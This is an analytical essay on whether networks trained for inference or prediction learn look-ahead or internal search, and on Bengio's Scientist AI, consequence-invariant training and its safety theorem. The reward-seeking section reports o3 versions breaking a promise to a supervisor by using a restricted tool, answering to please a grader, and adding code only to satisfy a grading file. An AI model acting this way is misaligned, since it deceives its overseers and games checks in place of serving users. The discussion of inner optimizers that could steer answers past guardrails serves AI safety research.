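A network may also have to infer what opponents will do. To predict bids in an auction, or the next move in a recorded chess game, it has to estimate the actions of people who are anticipating others. This can be very hard even when everyone is honest. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) considers people who each start with some private evidence and then repeatedly observe what their neighbors do. Working out what a perfectly rational member of the group should believe is PSPACE-hard. This problem has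 the alternation that ordinary inference lacks, because each person's action reflects a conclusion about other people's conclusions.

A network trained on such data could therefore benefit from representing moves, replies and the aims behind them. In the chess example, the aims would be the players', and an accurate network would predict a blunder when the player is likely to make one.

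## Has look-ahead or search been found in networks trained to infer or predict?

Researchers have found several structured algorithms inside networks trained to infer or predict, but no search over explanations. The best evidence of look-ahead comes from language models, at least one of which stores a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. Not finding search is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, because most of the inference tasks researchers have examined have no later steps to represent.

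### Beliefs about something hidden

The cleanest experiments use problems whose posterior can be calculated exactly. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on several such problems. In one, a random rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, far too many to memorize, but the posterior is simple. Outputs that have already appeared are impossible, and the others are equally likely. After 17 pairs, each of the three remaining outputs has a probability of one third.

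The transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average, compared with 1.85 bits for a network of the same size without attention. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the transformer's first layer sets up a separate direction for each possibility, the middle layers attend less and less to possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold.

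This is a kind of elimination, but hardly a search, because the network handles 20 outputs in parallel and never has to construct a complete rule. Even with a huge number of hypotheses, search is unnecessary if the answer depends only on a short summary of the evidence, which here is the list of outputs already used.

Another task used hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Every sequence came from a new model with five states, described at the start. The correct belief $b_{\text{new}}(j)$, the probability that the process is now in state $j$, follows from the beliefs one step earlier, $b_{\text{old}}$:

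$$b_{\text{new}}(j) \propto P(\text{symbol} \mid j)\,\sum_i b_{\text{old}}(i)\,P(i \to j)$$

The sum moves the old beliefs forward, using the probability $P(i \to j)$ that the process goes from state $i$ to state $j$. The other factor then gives more weight to states that often emit the observed symbol. The network's average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50 steps, so it had probably learned a general update rule. A version that Agarwal and colleagues trained without attention in the top two layers did nearly as well at 20 steps but had an error of 1.79 bits at 50. (The precision depends on tuning, since another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits.) The update uses only the past, so the network doesn't need to look ahead to compute it.

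Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in a transformer's activations. One of their examples shows that a belief can contain more than the next prediction requires. A process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). Someone who joins late and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. Someone who sees 1 and then 0 also gives the next digit even odds, but gives the digit after it only a 25 percent chance of being 0.

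Shai and colleagues tested this on a process that emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal observer can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-digit prediction. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to these beliefs. Distances in the network's representation closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95), but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (0.31). The network thus carries information about digits beyond the next one, although it was trained only to predict the next one. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how attention can update beliefs in parallel, whereas Bayes' rule would apply the updates one after another.

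That is close to learned look-ahead, but the belief is about the *current* hidden state and gives information about the future only because the future depends on that state. The evidence also comes from regression, which can't show that the network uses what it represents.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, intervened on the representation. They trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each on groups of three symbols. Each group has a cause with two possible values and two effects that each match the cause with probability $p$. Each effect adds or subtracts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ from the log odds of the cause. If $p$ is 0.8, one effect makes the matching value of the cause 80 percent likely, two that agree make it 94 percent likely, and two that disagree cancel out.

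For one set of symbols, the networks were never trained to infer the cause from both effects. They still could, less accurately than for the other sets but far better than a random baseline. Mohammadpour and Franke found a coordinate in the activations that represents the direction of the evidence. A later normalization step turns this coordinate into an approximate probability. Changing the internal representations shifted the networks' predictions as Bayes' rule requires. These networks approximate Bayesian inference by adding up evidence.

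### Predicting entries in a table

Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), of which TabPFN is the best known, apply amortized inference to practical problems. A PFN trains on a vast number of synthetic datasets drawn from a prior. It then takes a real table, such as patients with known diagnoses, and predicts a new patient's diagnosis in one pass.

A simple rule reproduces much of what one version of TabPFN does. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that the network's attention suddenly concentrates on a few rows of the table at layer 9 of 12 (counting from 0). The rule scores each label by adding up the shares of attention that go to rows with that label. These scores correlate at 0.89 with the network's probabilities, averaged over 49 datasets. When they forced the network to attend to all rows equally at this layer, accuracy fell from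 87 to 49 percent, no better than always guessing the most common label.

TabICLv2, a similar network with about the same accuracy, is well described by a different rule, which averages the representations of all rows with the same label and chooses the label whose average is nearest to the new row. Applying either network's rule to the other's activations reduced accuracy by 33 to 40 percentage points. Networks trained for much the same purpose can therefore learn different algorithms, as expected if the posterior determines only the answers. Biloš and colleagues present both rules as descriptions of behavior, not as complete accounts of the computation. But comparing a new case with known ones explains so much of the output that search can't contribute much on these datasets.

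PFNs also infer properties of a dataset that are not given as input. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave seven PFNs points from a wave, and a linear probe could read the wave's frequency from the activations of all seven ($R^2$ of at least 0.95). One of the networks had trained only on data from decision trees, which contain no waves. The researchers replaced this network's activations along the 16 directions most closely related to frequency, out of 192 dimensions, with those from another wave. This moved the predictions 68 percent of the way to those for the other wave, compared with 6 percent for 16 random directions, so the network uses the frequency information to make its predictions.

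Other results suggest that search in a PFN would be hard to detect:

- *The representation may change from one table to the next.* In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), probes could read the coefficients of a formula within one dataset but failed on others.
- *Steering may not carry over.* Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, computed a steering direction from some rows and found that it had almost no effect on others. The steering methods used on Leela and the Sokoban agents might therefore not work here.
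- *A single attention head may reveal nothing.* *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) examined whether attention between columns reflects which columns cause which. Individual heads were on average close to chance, but all six together contained the information.

### Gradient descent inside a network

Some prediction networks do appear to optimize something internally. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a network ten examples of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ from a random linear rule, followed by a new input $x$. A statistician could fit a linear model to the examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. If the weights start at zero, the prediction after one step is

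$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ the size of the step. Each known output counts in proportion to how similar its input is to the new one. An attention layer can compute this directly, since it also combines information according to similarity.

A single attention layer, trained without the usual normalization, made almost exactly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. The match held even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. Networks with more layers resembled several steps of gradient descent, with an added correction that made the steps more effective.

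These networks trained on the task of learning from examples. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues found similar behavior in networks that had trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each state $s_{t+1}$ is a fixed linear function of the state before it, and the proposed internal objective is

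$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

$\Phi$ is a temporary model of the sequence, held in the activations. Under their theory, the network must bring neighboring states together before it can compare them, and probes confirmed that the first layer does this. With a penalty on large values of $\Phi$, the best fit is also the mean of a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, so this optimization can perform Bayesian inference.

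*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer network learns to take one gradient step if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it doesn't learn ordinary gradient descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for trained networks that are themselves optimizers. The networks don't meet the stricter definition of internal search, because gradient descent improves one solution and never compares several. Their objective is also harmless, because it measures how well a model fits numbers already in the prompt, and the network's outputs can't change those numbers.

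### GFlowNets remain untested

A GFlowNet builds its output step by step, so look-ahead would be more useful to it than to a network that returns one number. But the existing interpretability work doesn't test for look-ahead. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) studied SynFlowNet, which assembles molecules from purchasable ingredients using known chemical reactions. Probes could predict a molecule's size, polarity and likely usefulness as a drug from the network's activations. They did nearly as well on an untrained copy of the network, so their results mostly reflected how the network encodes molecules rather than anything it had learned.

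They also traced which atoms influenced one of the network's decisions, but they chose the decision to stop building, after which no steps remain. No one can run patching experiments on this network because only its recorded activations survive. *GFlowState* (2026) presents a tool that shows which objects a GFlowNet explores during training. This helps users find missed regions but not read the network's internal computations.

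### Planned rhymes

Networks trained to predict text fall between these cases and chess. They have no game to win, but the right next word can depend on words that come much later. For example, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to lead up to a word that rhymes with the end of the first.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, prepares a couplet's rhyme at the line break, before writing the second line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. One of their prompts contains a line ending in "fright", which a model might follow with a line ending in "night".

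They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes worked much better than probes at the start of the second line, although the rhyming word came about eight words or word fragments later. On ordinary text, probes trained to predict eight steps ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. So the models don't generally represent text that far ahead, at least not in a form a linear probe can read.

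Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt whose first line ended differently, such as in "fear" instead of "fright". If the model had stored the rhyme there, the second line should now rhyme with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, the largest Gemma model they tested, this happened in up to 63 percent of cases. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the last word of the first line to the line break. In the other 13 models, the same replacement had little or no effect. Those models continued to use information from the last word of the first line, and changing the activations at that word often changed the rhyme.

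Most of these models therefore contain information about a future word but don't use it in that form. The probes may have picked up only the sound of the earlier word, which already determines what will rhyme. Gemma-3-27B is the best candidate for look-ahead, but the patch mainly shows that its stored information affects the rhyme itself. A stronger test would measure whether that information also changes the words leading up to the rhyme, as a future checkmate affects Leela's first move. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, after a patch from "fright" to "fear", a model continued the line with "someone would appear", and choosing "someone" makes it easier to end on "appear". This suggests that the patch also changed the earlier words, but a single sampled line can't establish the effect.

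It is also unclear whether text prediction alone can produce this behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the chat version of Gemma 3 were both trained by reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. Ma and Rui compare models of different families and sizes, but they don't compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Text prediction could plausibly be enough, because people who write couplets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, and predicting those words well requires taking the rhyme into account. Testing this would require training a model on text prediction alone, or at least testing a model before any other training.

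### Do the conditions in chess hold for posteriors?

Several things made it useful for Leela to look ahead and possible for researchers to notice:

1. *Later steps determine the right answer.* A knight sacrifice is good only because of the checkmate that follows. In the tasks with exact posteriors and in tables, the answer depends only on evidence the network already has, and it doesn't build an explanation in steps. Couplets meet this condition, and so do long explanations built piece by piece.
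2. *Simple rules fail.* Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that a weaker network got wrong, and they didn't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Nobody seems to have selected inference problems this way. In the problems studied so far, crossing out used outputs, adding up evidence or comparing similar rows goes a long way.
3. *The network has enough layers.* Leela has 15, and some versions of TabPFN have 12 or 18. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, found that early layers of six table-predicting networks already contain most of the information for a good prediction. They also trained a single layer to run repeatedly, and it performed about as well as a six-layer network with five times as many parameters. Depth therefore doesn't seem to be what keeps these networks from searching.
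4. *Researchers know where to look.* Each chess puzzle had one best line, and each move had its own squares. A posterior may instead be spread over a thousand explanations with 0.1 percent each. Erasing one would change the answer by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so patching could miss a network that considers all of them.

The inference experiments mostly didn't meet the first two conditions, which makes their negative results easy to explain. Those results don't show that an inference network would avoid look-ahead on harder problems. The most promising problems to test have a narrow posterior over explanations with several parts, where researchers could also trace a particular explanation.

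The evidence does show that training a network on the answers to a computationally intensive calculation can produce a structured algorithm inside it, as with the belief updates and the internal gradient descent. It doesn't show that such an algorithm selects outputs for the outcomes they lead to. In each inference network described above, the known internal quantities concern how well something fits the evidence. The planned rhyme does concern the model's own future text, but the experiments give no sign that the model selects it for its effect on a reader. A network's algorithm also needn't determine what the network does. Sandmann and colleagues found cases where Leela's look-ahead worked but its preference for safe play overrode it.

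### A matched test

The cleanest way to separate the effect of the training target from the effect of the problem would be to train two identical networks on the same trees. Each step in a tree would have a number, and a path's score would be the product of the numbers along it. One network would learn to choose the first step of the highest-scoring path. The other would learn the posterior probability of each possible first step of a hidden path, drawn at random with probability proportional to its score.

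Both answers can be worked out backward from the end of the tree, where every path starts with a value of 1:

$$V(s) = \max_{s'} w(s,s')\,V(s') \qquad\qquad F(s) = \sum_{s'} w(s,s')\,F(s')$$

Here $w$ is the number on the step from $s$ to $s'$. The two computations have nearly the same inputs and require nearly the same amount of work, differing only in that one takes a maximum and the other a sum. Each point in the tree would have its own set of activations, as each square does in Leela, so researchers would know which activations to examine.

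They could then probe both networks for the values of points further down the tree, using untrained copies as a control. To find out whether the networks use these values, they would overwrite the activations at one point with those from a tree in which a later number is different. The wet-grass tree, with scores of 4 and 4 in branch A and 6 and 0 in branch B, shows what to expect if the patch has the same effect as changing the score itself:

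| Change to a later score | Best-move network | Posterior network, probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | 57% |
| One of the 4s becomes 2 | B | 50% |
| The 6 becomes 3 | A | 73% |

Such a small tree would be too easy for the actual experiment. Following Jenner and colleagues, the researchers should use larger trees and keep those that a weaker network gets wrong. They should also vary the depth, because both networks might do no better than chance on a tree with many more levels than the networks have layers.

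The patches would test for look-ahead but not for search. To test for search, researchers would have to check whether a network compares several complete paths or only passes values back from one level to the next. The best-move network could drop a weak path as soon as it finds a better one, whereas the posterior network would have to keep every path that contributes noticeably to the sum.

If both networks look ahead to a similar extent, the structure of the problem matters more than whether the target is a best move or a posterior, and the evidence from chess would apply to inference networks that face similar problems. If only the best-move network looks ahead, the target affects whether look-ahead is learned. Training more networks on scores raised to the second, fourth or tenth power would then show whether look-ahead appears gradually as the target shifts from the posterior towards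 the single best path.

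## Does it matter that an inference network is not trained on the effects of its answers?

Training a network on the effects of its answers changes what training can favor, but apparently not whether the network learns to look ahead. Leela learned to look ahead from stored games that its own moves did not influence. But when training depends on the effects of a network's outputs, the network can learn to choose outputs for those effects, and reinforcement learning may already have produced something like this in a language model. Scientist AI would remove that dependence, and the 2026 safety argument depends largely on how much protection this gives.

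### Two training loops

AlphaZero's self-play training selects moves for their effects, at least within the game. If an unusual opening move leads to more wins, the network learns to play it more often.

The Scientist AI predictor would not be trained on the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues fix a dataset and a prior before training starts, and together these determine the posterior. Training only brings the predictor's answers closer to that posterior. If the predictor gives a bank a 30 percent chance of failing, the correction it receives doesn't depend on whether anyone would have acted on that answer.

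Training on a fixed dataset doesn't by itself keep a system from learning to pursue goals. Leela's data were fixed too, but Leela still learned to choose winning moves because the searches it learned from favored them. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text can also pick up the aims of the people who wrote it. Bengio and colleagues therefore also change the data, so that each record contains either a verified fact or the fact that someone made a claim. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the society published this in 2025. The predictor then has to account for why someone would write it, and the truth of the claim is only one possible explanation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, lists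 this as one of two main design choices, along with never rewarding the system for the real-world consequences of its answers.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Consequence-invariant training uses no signal that depends on the effects of deployed answers. Bengio and colleagues exclude such signals from the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice among checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved during training. This applies whether the effects are real, predicted or desired.

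The rule about checkpoints is easy to break without noticing, since developers tend to keep the most accurate version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's customers read the predictor's forecasts. If one checkpoint forecasts a 99 percent chance of a bank run, customers hurry to withdraw their money, and a run happens 99 percent of the time. If another forecasts a 20 percent chance, a run happens 20 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average cross-entropy of 0.06 and the second 0.50, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Developers who compared accuracy after deployment would therefore pick the checkpoint that causes bank runs, even though nobody gave either checkpoint a goal.

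In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes a more worrying version, in which biased predictions lead engineers to give the system more computing power. He would exclude anticipated effects from training as well as real ones. Otherwise, a system that modeled the effects of its own answers during training could bias its answers to lower its expected future errors, even before anyone deployed it.

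The predictor may still learn *about* consequences. Training can correct its answer to the question of how likely a run would be if it published a forecast of 99 percent. What happens after deployment can also enter a larger dataset for a later training run, as an ordinary observation. One way to keep the two apart is to split the objective:

$$J = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}) + J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\ \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

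$Q_{\text{past}}$ contains the predictor's explanations of the data, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ contains its forecasts. The stop-gradient, sg, lets the forecasts use the explanations but stops gradients from passing from the forecasts back to the explanations. Forecast errors can therefore change how the predictor forecasts, but not how it explains past data.

Consequence invariance also has a formal definition, based on symmetry. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a counter moves left or right along a number line at random, and the published forecast has some influence on the direction. Nothing in the prior distinguishes left from right. Consequence-invariant training must then be as likely to produce a given predictor from one start as to produce its mirror image from the mirrored start. A symmetric predictor can't steer the counter to +5. It would have to push right at +3, so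 by symmetry it would push left at −3, away from +5. It could still steer the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat that they don't analyze. The caveat looks serious, because the protection works only if someone can describe in words an equally probable counterpart to the outcome. It is hard to say what that counterpart would be for an event such as people losing control of an AI system.

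### Borderline cases

**Self-fulfilling predictions.** The bank has two forecasts that remain correct once published. Both satisfy the condition

$$q = Q\big(\text{run} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

where "do" marks an action that someone takes rather than an event that someone observes. The posterior gives a definite answer for each possible publication, but it doesn't determine which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that to the program around the predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This rule would select 20 percent. The system as a whole then chooses an answer for its effects, but it does so openly.

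For some questions, no forecast stays correct once people respond to it. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast probability of a jam is at least 50 percent, which cuts the true probability to 10 percent. When the forecast is lower, they crowd onto the road and raise the true probability to 90 percent. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 40 points, and the surrounding program can only choose the one with the smallest error.

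A GFlowNet's current proposals affect what it learns from next, much as in self-play. The same is true of the Explainer, a learned component of Scientist AI that proposes hypotheses for the predictor to evaluate. But the score of a finished explanation depends only on the prior and the evidence, so this loop doesn't reward either sampler for affecting the world. Simulated futures need more care because they can include events that result from the predictor's own published answers. Bengio and colleagues require that the predictor receive no correction through those answers.

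Learned tool use is probably the hardest case. Suppose the question is whether a server will be online tomorrow. Looking up its maintenance schedule makes the answer easier to predict, and shutting it down makes the answer easier still. Bengio and colleagues allow a tool call only if it reduces the error on the current question, supplies only information, and doesn't train the predictor to steer the world. These conditions exclude the shutdown. But Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a learned component for choosing tools should count an improvement in the training objective as success, and that measure alone might not exclude the shutdown. Restricting the component to tools that only read information would help. They concede that training the predictor itself on feedback from live interaction would bring back the pressure they want to remove.

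Even if each training run uses a fixed dataset, the developer may abandon designs that customers dislike between runs. This also selects designs by their consequences, but more slowly. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by not letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors, but a company with customers may find that rule hard to follow.

### Reward-seeking under reinforcement learning

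Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automated grader scores, for example by running tests on the model's code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this training teaches a model to follow the grader instead of its users or developers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

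Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one, because both behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the model on different synthetic documents to change what it believed. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The more the copies' behavior differed in the direction of what each believed the grader rewarded, the more reward-seeking the model was.

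They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
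| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. On 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence over harmless style choices also tended to grow during the run, while the balance of influence among other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, describes a user asking a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

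This is good evidence that training on outcomes can produce a goal nobody specified, but it comes mainly from one run of one model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The cause of the difference is unclear. *Physics of RL*, a toy-model analysis, suggests that the variety of training tasks matters, because attending to reward is useful in every task, while most other habits help in only a few.

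An inference network's loss function is also something like a grader. The network could learn to predict what is recorded in the data instead of what is true, and the two differ wherever a record is wrong. Separating claims from facts should reduce this problem, since a false claim is still a correct record of what someone said. The network also has much less opportunity to exploit its grader, because a predictor that returns a single probability can't change the data that determine the right answer. By contrast, one of the models that Højmark and colleagues describe found a grading file and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it.

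### What the theorem bounds

Even without a signal from consequences, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and the theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability of this. The designers first name a harmful event, $H$. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the log odds of $H$ compared with withholding it, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if its use raises the log odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit despite the guardrail. For example, if $H$ has a probability of 1 percent when the system withholds every answer and 2 percent when the predictor is in use, the log odds rise by 0.70, so the predictor would count as dangerous under a limit of 0.5.

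The bound is the product introduced earlier. It multiplies the largest dangerous share at any level of loss before training, which the paper labels $R_{\text{shell}}$, by the enrichment from training, $C_{\text{bad}}$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the share is at most $10^{-12}$ and that training multiplies it by at most $10^3$. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most $10^{-9}$. If training could multiply the share by $10^{12}$, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

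After training, the dangerous share at each level of loss is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end at each level, so it has the same bound. The proof also assumes that training can't reach predictors that were impossible at the start.

Bengio and colleagues measure harm by the posterior, so a predictor that sets off a hazard absent from the data can still count as safe. They also have to assume that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. A guardrail that lets each answer raise the log odds of harm by up to 0.02 would pass a hundred answers that each raise them by 0.01, and together these could nearly triple the odds. Their theorem doesn't cover adversarial questions or deliberate misuse, such as an attacker submitting 10,000 harmful plans in the hope that one gets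 through.

### Rarity and the evidence from chess

In his talk, Bengio argues that predictors with harmful goals are rare among all possible predictors, just as winning strategies are rare in Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, a random policy has a $10^{-200}$ chance of playing a winning strategy. Yet AlphaZero's training reliably finds winning strategies, because it rewards winning. The example therefore shows that the rarity of an outcome is little protection when training favours that outcome.

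The chess experiments suggest that this also holds for a network's internal workings, although nobody has applied the theorem to them. A network with random parameters almost certainly has nothing like the attention head that carries information from Leela's follow-up move back to its first move. Training produced that head, presumably because the head lowered the loss.

The theorem allows for this by comparing only predictors with similar loss. Suppose one random network in $10^{30}$ looks ahead and one in $10^{33}$ matches Leela's accuracy. If most ways of reaching that accuracy involve look-ahead, 90 percent of the accurate networks might have it. So even if look-ahead is rare among all possible predictors, $R_{\text{shell}}$ may not be small.

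Unlike look-ahead, which made Leela more accurate, dangerous errors make a predictor less accurate, because any departure from the posterior does. The safety argument therefore requires that, among equally accurate predictors, dangerous errors are rare and training doesn't favor them.

Bengio and colleagues offer a geometric argument for the first premise. If 10,000 out of a billion possible questions matter for some harm, and a predictor's errors fall at random, those questions account on average for one part in 100,000 of its squared error. They are astronomically unlikely to account for even 1 percent. But a network's errors don't fall at random, because the same parameters produce all its answers.

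Releasing an answer makes no difference to the risk of harm in nearly all cases, so a network with limited capacity might learn to predict no difference by default. If the true risk is 1 percent when the system withholds an answer and 2 percent when it releases it, a network that predicts 1 percent both times adds only 0.004 to its cross-entropy on the second question. But the guardrail would then pass every answer. Because these errors all have one cause, they could be common among fairly accurate predictors even if none of them has a goal.

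Giving questions about harm a minimum weight in training, as the paper requires, should increase the training loss from this shortcut. Bengio and colleagues also suggest starting the network with all its probabilities near 50 percent, so that it doesn't begin by giving risks a low probability. That helps a guardrail that checks the risk itself, but theirs checks the difference between two probabilities, which is zero if the network answers 50 percent to both questions. They acknowledge that their estimate of rarity could collapse if dangerous errors lie in directions where the network can vary with little effect on its loss. The habit of answering "no difference" could be one of those errors.

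The second premise, that training doesn't favor dangerous predictors among equally accurate ones, is about correlation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. In a small simulated policy, reward depended on action quality, which was correlated with an otherwise irrelevant trait. The equation closely matched how common the trait became. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

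Both works study reinforcement learning, but accidental correlation could also affect an inference network. Even a slight advantage can compound. If each training step increased the dangerous share by 1 percent, the share would grow a trillionfold in about 2,800 steps. Consequence-invariant training removes the most obvious source of such an advantage, but one could still arise by accident.

Bengio and colleagues express this in a sharper bound, in which the dangerous share at a given level of loss is at most

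$$\exp\big(K + K^{\mu} + \log N - d\,\Psi\big)$$

Here $d\Psi$ measures geometric rarity, with $d$ roughly the number of possible questions. $N$ is the number of error patterns that would lead to harm, and $K^{\mu}$ measures how unevenly the starting networks are spread. $K$ measures how well the information available during training, such as gradients, would identify the dangerous predictors. The bound is useful only if $d\Psi$ is much larger than the other terms combined. The proposed test of $K$ is to group networks with similar loss and check whether their gradients predict a stand-in for danger. This seems more informative than further arguments about rarity, because it addresses the premise that the chess evidence leaves most open to doubt.

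### If the predictor contains an optimizer

The theorem applies whether or not the predictor searches internally. Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry about inner optimizers by arguing that the source of the errors makes no difference. An inner optimizer, an ordinary approximation error and a mistaken belief in a hidden malicious actor would all have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong answers about harm, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ cover that pattern.

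This makes the argument general, but coordinated errors would require the least coincidence if the network contained an inner optimizer, because one compact procedure could produce thousands of errors that serve the same end. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favor compact procedures when a network faces many different situations. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

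The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which should make a long plan harder to carry out, but this safeguard seems weak. A chess network can play a coherent game without any memory of its own because the board shows what has happened so far. The context of a question to the predictor can similarly include a history of earlier questions.

The Explainer provides a better check. It has to put the hypotheses behind an answer into words, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. An inner optimizer would therefore either appear in the explanations or have to keep them consistent while distorting the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may contain beliefs it can't express in words. They don't rule out an optimizer that gives coherent explanations in general but steers the answers that matter for safety. They expect such steering to raise the loss, but if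 it affected only rare questions, the average loss would hardly change. Consequence-invariant training wouldn't reward this optimizer for influencing the world, but it also wouldn't remove it as long as its answers to the training questions were accurate.

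## Would search inside an inference network amount to agency?

Search would make an inference network an optimizer by the usual definition, but not necessarily an agent. That definition, from Hubinger and colleagues, covers any internal search through "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" if the system represents its objective internally. Explanations presumably count as "similar", and the objective can be about anything.

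Suppose a network has to recover a scrambled code from a printout, and it does this by internally scrambling several candidate codes, comparing each result with the printout and keeping the code that matches. That is enough to make it an optimizer, because it searches, scores and selects. But its objective is to match a printout that already exists. None of its answers could change the printout, and the search would pick the same code even if nobody ever read the answer. A chess network that searched would score each candidate move by the position it leads to, and playing the move brings that position about.

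The definition depends on how a system works inside, not on how it behaves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't optimize anything; the optimizer was the person who designed it. For detecting hidden agency, the definition is therefore too broad, because it includes the network that finds codes, and also too narrow, because it would exclude a network that steered events by rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world.

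A search can also have the wrong objective without having a goal in the world. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for red things, and would then go to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors. Similarly, if the shortest explanation that fits is nearly always the most probable one in training, an inference network might learn to search for short explanations. It would then go wrong wherever a longer explanation is more probable. That could make it a poor guardrail, but its errors would depend on the length of explanations, not on the effects of its answers.

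### Searching without steering

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected early on to defining optimization by search alone. In *Selection vs Control*, he points out that Hubinger and colleagues cover selection, which compares candidates, but leave out control. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without comparing candidates.

In 2020 he applied this distinction to trained networks. His later essay *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* defines a mesa-searcher as a network that pursues an objective with an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner. A mesa-controller is any network whose strategies effectively steer towards an objective, even if it has only memorized what works. Demski counts mesa-searchers among the mesa-controllers, which makes sense for searches that look for ways to achieve something. With searches for explanations, the two properties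 come apart:

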